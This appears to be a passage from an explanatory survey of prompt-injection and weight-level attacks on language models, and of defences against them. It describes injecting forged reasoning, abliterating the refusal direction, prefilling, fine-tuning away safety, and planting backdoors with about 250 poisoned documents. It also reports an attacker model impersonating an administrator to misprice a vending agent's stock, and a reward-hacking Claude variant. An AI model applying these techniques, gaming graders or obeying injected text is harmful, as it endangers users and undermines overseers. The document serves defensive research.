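Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models internally keep the information about a text's source that the argument assumes is lost. They placed each passage of ordinary web text inside five different role tags: system, user, tool output, the model's answer, and its written reasoning. They then trained a simple linear classifier, or role probe, to identify the surrounding tag from a token's internal vector. Because the passages were the same for every tag, the classifier could learn only from the traces the tags left in the vectors.

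The team applied the classifier to a short conversation about gardening in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. With correct tags, the classifier gave the reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being the model's reasoning. This fell to 83% when all the tags were removed. When the whole conversation was placed inside user tags, it was 85% again, and the probability that the passages came from the user was only 2%. The style of the passages was enough for the classifier to identify them as reasoning, and the contradictory tags made almost no difference.

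The pattern also held for text inside tool tags, where the mail assistant would see a stranger's email. Across 200 real conversations and four models, the team moved users' messages into tool tags, and the classifier still put the probability that they came from the user at 76% to 88% on average. Position also mattered. Text looked less and less like a system prompt the further it was from the start of the context, and inserting system tags didn't change that.

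To test whether this affects behaviour, Ye and colleagues wrote false reasoning in a model's own style and added it to user messages containing harmful requests. Six OpenAI models from 2025 complied with about 60% of the requests on average, compared with at most 4% under the ordinary attacks used for comparison. Absurd justifications worked nearly as well as plausible ones. When the team rephrased the false reasoning to remove the style but keep the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The models evidently didn't weigh the argument as they would someone else's.

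In a further experiment, the team wrapped a command to steal a file in 212 different framings and hid it in web pages that an agent had to summarise. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the classifier scored the command as least like user text, and 70% of the time in the group where it scored the command as most like user text. Other differences between the framings might partly explain this relationship, but it persisted among framings that claimed the same role.

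These results explain much of why injection works, and they fit Edelman and colleagues' finding that plain text imitating a role can mislead current commercial models. They don't establish the missing premise in the impossibility argument, because a linear classifier reads certain directions in the model's internal space, and information about the true source could remain in other directions that have little effect on what the model does. The four models also had between 20 and 120 billion weights, well below the largest in use.

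### Giving data its own embeddings

If a model judges a text's source by its style, one remedy is to encode the source in each token's embedding. In *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024), the harness assigns each token a level $h$ in a four-level hierarchy, and the model adds a learned vector for that level to the token's usual embedding.

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, use a rotation instead. If $E_x$ is the usual embedding of token $x$, the model receives

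$$e(x)=\begin{cases}E_x & \text{if } x \text{ is part of an instruction}\\[2pt] R\,E_x & \text{if } x \text{ is part of the data}\end{cases}\qquad R=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\oplus\cdots\oplus\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix $R$ splits the vector into pairs of numbers and turns each pair by 90 degrees, so (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The result has the same length as the original and is at right angles to it. $R$ is fixed, so the method adds no weights to train, but the model must be fine-tuned to read rotated text. The harness selects which tokens to rotate, and nothing in an email can change that selection.

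The team fine-tuned six models of 7 to 13 billion weights on about 52,000 ordinary instruction examples, none of them attacks. Compared with the same models using special tokens and a warning in the prompt, ASIDE raised separation by 12.3 to 44.1 points. On BIPIA-text, a set of indirect injections, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. On StruQ, another set, it fell from 45.6% to 28.1% for familiar types of attack and from 45% to 36% for unfamiliar ones. Adding a learned vector, as in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, brought no consistent improvement.

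The difference may arise because the rotation keeps instruction and data tokens easier to tell apart in later layers. With either method, a classifier on the internal vectors could distinguish them perfectly at the input, but in later layers the added vector lost most of its advantage over an ordinary model, while the rotation kept more of its advantage. The rotation also affects behaviour directly. When the researchers left a planted request's embeddings unrotated and changed nothing else, the model obeyed the request almost twice as often.

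Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE as an example of the separation their theorem calls for. With ASIDE, the source of the text can be recovered at the input without error. This removes one obstacle, but attacks still succeed because the model must also learn, from a finite set of examples, how to act on the source.

The original tests also covered only single exchanges and attacks written in advance. Results didn't change on average on RuLES, a benchmark in which users try to make a model break its rules. Penman found three defects in the code that ASIDE used for TensorTrust, another benchmark of this kind, so the 8.6-point gain there is uncertain.

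*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the ASIDE paper, reports less favourable results from applying ASIDE to gpt-oss-20b. The modified model completed only 10% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office jobs for agents, and almost none in three similar benchmarks, because it rarely produced usable tool calls. It did as well as the original on single multiple-choice questions, but with five worked examples before each question, its accuracy on a hard set fell from 68% to 52%. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the cause is the narrow fine-tuning data, which contained only single exchanges, so the rotation itself may not be at fault. They also report that their own method resists adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence, better than ASIDE does.

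### Labels inside the attention formula

That method adds the missing term to attention. Each head learns a gate, a number between 0 and 1, for each combination of reading and source text, and adds its logarithm to the attention score:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{qK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}+\log\sigma(g)\right)$$

The gates are written $\sigma(g)$. Adding the logarithm of 0.1 to a score multiplies the resulting weight by 0.1 before softmax makes the weights sum to one. If a word from the owner and a word from a stranger have equal scores, and their gates are 1 and 0.1, the split between them changes from 50–50 to 91–9. Each head has its own gates, so some heads can give the email less weight while others still use its content. The method trains only 18,432 numbers in gpt-oss-20b.

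Shilov and colleagues tested a gated version of gpt-oss-20b with attacks that another model had learned by trial and error. The best of these succeeded 97% of the time against the model without a defence, 85% against a version defended by training alone, and 10% against the gated version. An attacker with the weights could still succeed 50% of the time against the gated version, but needed about three times as much computation as against the other two.

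*Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) combines source embeddings with a single table of attention penalties that all heads share. Attackers who had the weights succeeded 1.4% to 1.6% of the time against Llama-3-8B with these additions. Removing the penalties and keeping the embeddings raised the success rate of ordinary attacks from under 1% to between 68% and 90%. This suggests that the penalties provide most of the protection, though the model was trained with them and so had little reason to learn to rely on the embeddings.

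The low figures need a serious qualification, because Zhang and colleagues' training data labelled the planted instruction as untrusted and the document around it as permitted. A mail harness can't label them separately because it can't identify which sentence is the attack. It would have to label the whole email as untrusted, and they acknowledge that their model also suppresses legitimate text with that label, so the assistant would have trouble reading the plumber's invoice.

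Penman's method leaves the text readable. Small trained networks adjust the model's internal vectors at tokens the harness has marked, in every layer but the first, without changing the original weights. With marks that mean "do not execute", Qwen3.5-9B's separation of instructions and data rose from 24.3% to 98.8%, and the model could still quote all 500 test passages exactly. Attack success on AgentDojo fell from 12.8% to zero. When an attacking model adapted its injections to the defence, 10.8% succeeded. An attacker with access to the weights succeeded on 72% of 50 items, and further training against such attacks reduced this to 14%.

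In each of these designs, no text can forge or remove the label. But the model's response to the label is still learned, so an attacker can look for text that disrupts that response.

### A request the owner wants carried out

All the methods above also need someone to decide in advance which text is data, and that is hard with email. In an example from *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, a user asks an assistant to summarise some messages. One is from Daniel, who is planning a team event and asks for a reply with the subject "Confirm". The model sends the reply. Daniel meant no harm, but this is still a mistake because the user asked only for a summary.

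If the user had typed "Deal with Daniel's email", the same reply would probably have been right. A model that perfectly separated instructions from data could still send it, because it would treat Daniel's words as information about what he wants and follow the user's instruction to deal with his email. But "deal with" doesn't specify how much the user has delegated, which would matter if Daniel had also asked for the home addresses of everyone on the team.

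Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, build this dependence on circumstances into their definitions. They begin with an ideal function that identifies which inputs acted as instructions for a particular action. To do so it needs the action, the model and everything in the context, so the text alone doesn't determine the answer. A second function, $H_a$, equals 1 if the action serves the user's objective and 0 if it doesn't. An indirect prompt injection has occurred when

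$$\exists\, s\notin S_{\mathrm{auth}}\quad\text{and}\quad H_a=0,$$

that is, when at least one source of the instructions the agent followed is not an authenticated party and the action doesn't serve the objective. If someone asks a cooking assistant to follow a recipe from a website, "bake at 350°F" comes from a stranger and is harmless. A request to delete a particular file can be routine maintenance or sabotage, depending on who made it and what the user wanted.

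On this account, whether a passage is an instruction depends on what it does on a particular occasion. Grammar is a poor guide, since a recipe consists of commands, while "Our bank details have changed" contains none but can redirect a payment. A fixed label on every email is therefore a rough substitute for judging what the user meant to delegate. Siu and colleagues present their functions as ideals that real systems can only approximate.

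The paper's formal definition of a secure action also has a flaw. Its condition on sources holds if the source is authenticated or $H_a=1$, but the definition separately requires $H_a=1$ for every secure action, so the condition on sources never excludes anything. In the paper's own example, a recipe page tells the assistant which of the user's payment cards to use for the ingredients. The purchase serves the objective and the formula permits it, but the paper calls it a violation. A repair would have to record which choices the user has delegated, such as the choice of ingredients but not of the card.

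Sometimes a user's instruction has to leave a dangerous choice to the data. If the user types "Pay the plumber's invoice", the account number has to come from the invoice. If a fraudster has changed that number, even a model that separates instructions from data perfectly will pay the fraudster. Non-executable memory has a comparable weakness. Pant and colleagues recall that attackers got around it by reusing code that was already in the program. Likewise, the altered invoice contains no instruction and relies on the user's. Ordinary software in the harness could catch the change by comparing the account number with the one on earlier invoices.

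## Training a model to rank its sources

A developer can also train the model to give some sources priority over others without changing its architecture. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed this in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). Each role tag has a level of privilege, from system (the highest) through developer and user to tool result (the lowest). When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher level.

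Suppose the mail assistant's operator forbids it to disclose colleagues' home addresses. If the owner asks for one, the operator's rule takes precedence. The owner's request for a summary takes precedence over a request in the plumber's email for a bank statement. If the owner wants the summary in French, nothing conflicts with that request, so the model should comply.

The hierarchy is a preference the model learns in training, and no software enforces it. It can therefore fail when a text's style leads the model to treat the text as coming from a different source, as in Ye and colleagues' tests.

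### From conflicting instructions to a preference

Training requires conversations in which the sources disagree. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks in which a higher-level message sets a rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and a lower-level message has an empty slot where an attacker can write anything. A program then checks whether the model's reply broke the rule.

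Such checks can be wrong. In one task, the system prompt banned Unicode emojis, symbols and pictograms. The automated attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the grading code counted the reply as a violation. Training on that result would teach a model to refuse a harmless request.

One way to learn from these conversations is to compare replies in pairs. For a context $x$ that contains a planted request, let $y^+$ be a reply that does the owner's task and $y^-$ one that does the stranger's. Direct preference optimisation, a common training method, adjusts the weights to reduce

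$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability of a reply under the model being trained and $\pi_0$ is its probability under the original model. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a fixed scale. With $\beta=1$, the loss starts at 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good reply and halves that of the bad one, the loss falls to 0.22. The loss keeps falling as the gap widens but never reaches zero.

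OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies and earns a reward for ignoring the planted instruction and finishing the user's task. Both methods depend on the attacks in the training data. Wallace and colleagues note that the sets of attacks collected from human testers are small, so models learn to resist the patterns in them but remain vulnerable to other attacks.

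### An attacker that learns

GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026, is a language model trained to produce attacks. In each round, software picks a task, a defending model and a goal for the attacker, such as sending a secret key to an outside server. GPT-Red is allowed to change one tool result or a few unprivileged files. It typically sees the user's latest message and the original content of what it can edit. It can test drafts on the defender, read its responses, and revise before submitting a final version.

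GPT-Red earns a reward if its final attack is valid and reaches its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task. Training updates both models, so an attack stops earning a reward once the defender has learned to resist it. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders with different strengths led it to look for each one's weaknesses. The full run started from GPT-5.5 and used roughly as much computation as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent production models.

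Early in training, GPT-Red's attacks were plain commands to ignore previous instructions. Later ones imitated the defending model's reasoning, a technique that Ye and colleagues found independently. When such attacks came from the user, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of them, while GPT-5.6, whose training included GPT-Red's attacks, resisted 95.9%.

GPT-Red also worked against a real system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office and takes messages from staff. GPT-Red had only a description and a simulation of the system to work from. By posing as a trusted administrator, it got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer that for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order.

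To see how far the defence generalised, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept some datasets, and all agentic coding tasks, out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted just over 50% to 89% of attacks across these indirect tests. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for scenarios from a public competition, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. Those tests left out a deployed product's extra safeguards, which could lower the attack success rate further. Wallace and colleagues expect each more robust model to help train a stronger attacker, which can then improve the next model, but they write that "robustness remains far from solved".

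### Fixed lists and weak attackers

Replaying known attacks is the easiest way to measure robustness. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for eleven open-weight models, each tested with one fixed message that poses as the user. In 949 simulated episodes, the message never worked on Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but it succeeded 43.4% of the time on Inkling 1T. Adding a short policy to the developer's message, telling the model to treat tool results as data, cut Inkling's rate to 1.1%. An explicit higher-level rule evidently helps a model apply the hierarchy.

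With zero successes in 949 episodes, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. That bound holds only for this message in this harness, and Reflection warns that the test doesn't cover attackers who adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, had already shown adaptive attacks getting past defences whose reported attack success rates were near zero.

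The same problem affects recent models. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6-Luna on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 560 injection cases in which agents shop, manage code and handle daily tasks. The benchmark's fixed attack never worked, and neither did attacks from a small language model without special training. After reinforcement learning against other models, the same small model succeeded in 21.4% of single attempts and in 47.3% of cases within ten attempts.

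Training such an attacker is difficult because it learns by comparing successes with failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability $s$, a batch of $K$ attempts contains at least one of each with probability

$$1-(1-s)^K-s^K.$$

With a success rate of one in ten thousand and batches of ten, only one batch in a thousand contains a success the attacker can learn from. When Yin and colleagues trained an attacker directly against two versions of GPT-5.6, called Luna and Terra, its success rate stayed at 0%. They then trained the attacker against the weaker GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra, so that it already had occasional successes to learn from at each stage. This attacker succeeded within ten attempts in 93.8% of cases on Luna and 45.0% on Terra. The earlier 0% therefore resulted from the attacker having no successes to learn from, and was little evidence that the models were robust.

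The result also shows a limit of adversarial training, which is that a model that resists the attacker it trained with may still be vulnerable to another. Fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts worked on GPT-5.6, yet an attacker with only four billion weights succeeded in 18.3% of single attempts on Terra. The two teams used different tasks, and Yin and colleagues set the models to a lower reasoning effort, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. The small attacker also succeeded within ten attempts in 87.1% of cases on a Qwen model that other researchers had trained specifically to resist adaptive injections.

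### A public competition

People may find attacks that automated testers miss. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and government institutes in late 2025. The 464 participants, competing for a $40,000 prize pool, made 271,588 distinct attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded.

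The organisers wrote 41 scenarios in which agents called tools, edited code or operated a computer through screenshots. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. An attacker who controls part of a marketing email tries to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if a program confirmed the harmful action and a judging model found that the assistant's reply to the user concealed it.

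Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They averaged 4.8% for tool use, 3.1% for computer use and 2.5% for coding. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios, which they built from real transcripts, may have looked more like the models' safety training data.

These rates are hard to apply to the mail assistant. Participants saw the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, whereas a stranger writing to the owner would have to guess. But the concealment rule lowers the rates. The more robust models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts, and over half of those attempts were counted as failures because the reply did not conceal the action. An owner whose bank statement has gone to a stranger is harmed even if the assistant mentions it afterwards.

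The success rate also depends on whether it is measured per attempt or per scenario. Of roughly 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, 0.5% succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, at least one attempt succeeded in each of the 37.

Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who practices on a weak open model may therefore learn little about how to attack the strongest models, but an attack that works on a strong model is likely to work on many others. A family of 63 nearly identical attacks, which presented the situation as a simulation with a control panel, succeeded in 21 scenarios and on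 nine models.

More capable models were not reliably safer. Attack success rates correlated only weakly with scores on a test of scientific reasoning, and the correlation was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on that test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to how each developer trains its models.

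### Developers' figures for different settings

OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks on the hierarchy and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. The second figure matters more to the owner of a mailbox, and it means that about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded. GPT-5.6 also resisted direct attacks better than indirect ones. This is probably because a direct attack usually conflicts with an explicit rule, while an indirect one is embedded in material that the model needs for its task.

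Anthropic's figures have improved with successive models. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, had the best result so far on an outside prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan. In coding tests with an adaptive attacker and 200 attempts per scenario, the attack success rate was 0.41%, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026). The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* notes that the next version improved further against indirect injection. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2.

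A model's resistance to attack can vary widely between settings, which a single score doesn't show. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, no attack succeeded in a coding setting, but 78.6% succeeded within 200 attempts in a graphical one. A company that read only the coding result could badly underestimate the risk of an assistant that operates a web browser.

### One attempt and fifteen

Developers often publish a rate for a single attempt and another for several. If every attempt succeeded independently with the same probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts would be $1-(1-p)^n$. The measured rates are lower:

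| Model and source | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, Anthropic | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra, Yin and colleagues | 18.3% | 10 | 87% | 45.0% |
| GPT-6-Luna, Yin and colleagues | 21.4% | 10 | 91% | 47.3% |

The gap suggests that some scenarios are much more vulnerable than others. If scenario $i$ has its own success probability $p_i$, the expected result over $N$ scenarios is

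$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(1-(1-p_i)^n\big)\;\le\;1-(1-\bar p)^n,$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the $p_i$. The two sides are equal for several attempts only if all scenarios are equally vulnerable. Suppose that attacks work 5% of the time in a tenth of the scenarios and never in the rest. The average for one attempt is 0.5%, and after fifteen attempts it is 5.4%, close to the figure for Claude Opus 4.8. Other distributions would fit as well, but GPT-6-Luna's results show differences of this kind directly. Within ten attempts, the attacker succeeded in 80.0% of the code-management cases and 15.0% of the shopping cases.

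In the invented example, the success rate would level off at 10% however many times the attacker tried, whereas the independence formula predicts 63% after 200 attempts. The average for one attempt is therefore a poor predictor of what a persistent attacker can achieve, or of how well any particular owner's assistant will resist, since that assistant may block almost every attack or fail within a few tries.

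The gap isn't a safety margin either, because Yin and colleagues' attacker wrote its ten attempts without learning from the failed ones. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker who revises after each failure succeeds more often than one who makes the same number of separate attempts.

### Whether a low rate is low enough

There is a good case that training is solving the problem. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the competition's successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack that OpenAI replayed from the competition, except one that the grader had wrongly counted as a success. Real attackers also tend to know less about their target than testers do. If automated attackers keep improving, developers may find most weaknesses before criminals do.

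However, the replayed attacks are a fixed list, and the results against new attackers are much less reassuring. A low attack success rate also protects less when attackers can easily try many times and reuse what works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had succeeded once on the Claude and GPT models in the competition, at least half worked again. A criminal can therefore develop an attack on a rented copy of a model and send it to many people who use the same model.

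Clustering limits what an attacker gains by trying one owner repeatedly, but it does not protect against mass mailing. If a hostile email works on 0.2% of the assistants that read it, sending it to a million assistants will compromise about 2,000 of them, however unevenly the vulnerability is spread. Training that cut the success rate to 0.02% would reduce this to about 200, sparing about 1,800 owners. But the sender could offset this by writing to ten times as many people, and the damage from each compromised assistant would still depend on what it has permission to do.

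## Behaviour stored in the weights: refusals, fine-tuning and backdoors

A model's weights store its grammar, factual knowledge and programming skill together with its tendencies to refuse to write phishing emails and to follow its owner's instructions over a stranger's. There is no separate list of rules. Training adjusted all these weights together, so a developer can't lock the refusals and leave the rest open. Anyone who can edit the weights or slip text into the training data may be able to change what the model refuses.

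### One direction for refusal

In 2024, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, showed how simple such an edit can be. They gave 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights, 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. For each group they averaged the model's internal vectors at the end of the prompt, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space. If $\hat r$ is that direction, scaled to length one, the following operation erases it from a vector $x$:

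$$x' = x-(\hat r^{\top}x)\,\hat r$$

In two dimensions, with $\hat r=(1,0)$, removing the component along $\hat r$ turns the vector (3, 2) into (0, 2). Erasing the direction from every vector sharply reduced the models' refusals of harmful requests. Adding the direction increased refusals, and Gemma 7B then declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

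A holder of the weights can make the erasure permanent by editing the matrices so that their outputs have no component along $\hat r$. This edit, which practitioners call abliteration, requires no further training and no examples of harmful answers. On a benchmark of 159 harmful requests, it raised Qwen 7B's compliance from 7.0% to 79.2%. The edited Llama-2 7B complied with 22.6% of requests under its default system prompt and 79.9% without it. Someone running their own copy can leave that prompt out, so it offers little protection.

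Later work confirmed that adding a direction can control refusal, but found more than one such direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of incomplete questions and of requests beyond the model's abilities. The cosine similarity between two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles, was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of them made the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal.

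Erasing the safety direction was more selective. Refusals on safety grounds collapsed, but the models still turned down roughly 30% to 50% of the incomplete or impossible requests. Erasing a direction computed from all 11 kinds together suppressed refusals broadly. *Minionese* (2026) summarises two further revisions from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it. These findings do not make abliteration harder, because an attacker needs only one direction that works.

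### The first few words of an answer

The other finding of 2024 concerns where in an answer safety training takes effect. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained models with the base models they came from. They took harmful requests $x$ with harmful answers $y$ already written and measured, at each position $k$, how far the two models disagreed about the next token $v$:

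$$D_k=\sum_{v}\pi_{\mathrm{safe}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{safe}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

Here $y_{<k}$ is the part of the answer before position $k$, and $D_k$ is zero if the two models' probabilities match for every token. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would.

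The first few tokens were also enough to make a base model look safe. Llama-2-7B without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of test requests. Starting its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut the rate to 2.1%, because text that begins with an apology rarely goes on to give instructions. Training can therefore achieve good safety scores by teaching a model little more than how to begin a refusal.

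Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why safety training teaches models to refuse only at the start of an answer. People who write example conversations rarely begin a harmful answer and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own answers, and once these reliably open with a refusal, it gets no practice at stopping a harmful answer partway through.

An attacker can exploit this by writing the start of the model's answer, a technique called prefilling. The chat template described earlier ends with the markers that open the assistant's message. Prefilling adds a few words of agreement after them, and the model continues from there. The attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50% as Qi and colleagues supplied more tokens of a harmful answer.

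The weakness persists in newer models. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested 50 open-weight models from six providers. Prefilling produced harmful answers from all of them, often with success rates above 95%. Larger models were generally no more robust than smaller ones.

On a hosted service, the provider's server writes the markers and can refuse any request that supplies the start of the model's answer, which is called prefilling. This is a real control because ordinary software enforces it. When Qi and colleagues wrote their paper, Anthropic offered prefilling to customers as a way to steer Claude. Blocking prefilling doesn't stop a related attack, in which the user searches for a string of characters that makes the model itself begin with words of agreement. Someone who runs the model on their own machine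 also controls the start of every answer.

Training can also extend safety behaviour further into the answer. Qi and colleagues did this by training on examples that begin with harmful text and then switch to a refusal. *INSEP* (2026), which proposes a defence against abliteration, trains the model to refuse after an opening chosen at random from a pool of 86. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100. Its staged method scored 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard preference training, and its models resisted prefilling better.

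*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) uses the model's separate representation of harm. If software interrupts a harmful answer with the markers that normally open an assistant message, the model's internal vectors at those markers indicate harm far more clearly than the vectors at the answer's own words. A provider could use this signal to stop the answer, but someone who holds the weights could skip the check.

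### What fine-tuning can undo

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small set of examples. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates of the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The updates changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of the answer most, which helps explain why so few updates were enough.

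Someone without the weights may still be able to do this, because some providers let customers upload examples and fine-tune a hosted model. The provider can then intervene at the upload and in the training procedure. Qi and colleagues propose a procedure that penalises large changes to the probabilities of the first tokens. It made safety training more durable, but it only helps where the provider runs the fine-tuning.

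Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. Qi and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which fine-tuning on harmless data made models less safe. A company that fine-tunes a mail assistant on its own correspondence should therefore repeat the safety tests afterwards. These experiments measured only refusals, but training also stores resistance to prompt injection in the weights, so the company should test that too.

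Fine-tuning sometimes changes a model's behaviour well beyond the subject of the training examples. Betley and colleagues discovered that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour et al., 2026) reports the same effect under other training conditions, including reinforcement learning. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo et al. (2026) found that a model can learn to misbehave on only one subject, but that this took an extra penalty in training. Their explanation is that ordinary training tends to produce misbehaviour across subjects because this fits the examples better and survives disturbances to the weights better.

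The spread has limits. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment from August 2026, in which researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The resulting model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, cheated readily on graded tasks. On tasks without hacking or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model, and it still refused to help with a terrorist plot. But when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible, they could get it to help with such things. A test that omits the relevant cue would miss this behaviour, and attackers can plant such a cue deliberately.

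### Backdoors

A backdoor is harmful behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase, appears in its input. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing is likely to miss the backdoor. An altered chat template can have the same effect without changing the weights, but poisoned training data puts the backdoor in the weights, where nobody can find it by reading the accompanying files.

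In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then the trigger, then random tokens. A successfully poisoned model produced gibberish after the trigger and coherent text otherwise.

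The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

If the number of poisoned documents needed is constant, a larger training set gives no protection. It even helps the attacker, who has more places to put the same 250 documents. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. At the average length of these poisoned documents, that would mean about 7,000 documents for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest, so larger models would be much harder to poison.

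A constant number of poisoned documents is also hard to catch by sampling. A reviewer who reads a random thousandth of the documents has about a 78% chance ($0.999^{250}$) of missing all 250.

Gibberish is a mild harm. In the mail assistant, a stranger could use it to cause a loss of availability by putting the trigger in an email. Souly and colleagues also tested a worse behaviour at the fine-tuning stage, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when they were followed by a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. The figure of 250 may not apply to larger models or to a backdoor that makes an agent send files to a stranger. They did not test such a backdoor, and their largest model was less than a hundredth the size of today's largest open models. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor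 that switched the model's output from English to German.

### Clean data that strengthens a poison

Clean data can have the opposite effect when mixed with poisoned data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told one copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They fine-tuned a second copy on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German, although earlier work had shown that a model can pick up another's traits from such unrelated data if both started from the same weights.

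Next, the team added 100,000 number lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name. The fine-tuned model then responded in German to 72% of questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Longer training didn't explain the result, because the same number of training steps on the poisoned lists alone had no effect. Twenty times as many poisoned lists produced German at most 4% of the time.

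A simple calculation conveys the explanation that Clarke and colleagues propose. Let $a$ be how strongly the model associates German with the number task, and $b$ how strongly it associates German with the name Michael. Each poisoned example contains both the task and the name, so it only teaches the model that

$$a+b=1.$$

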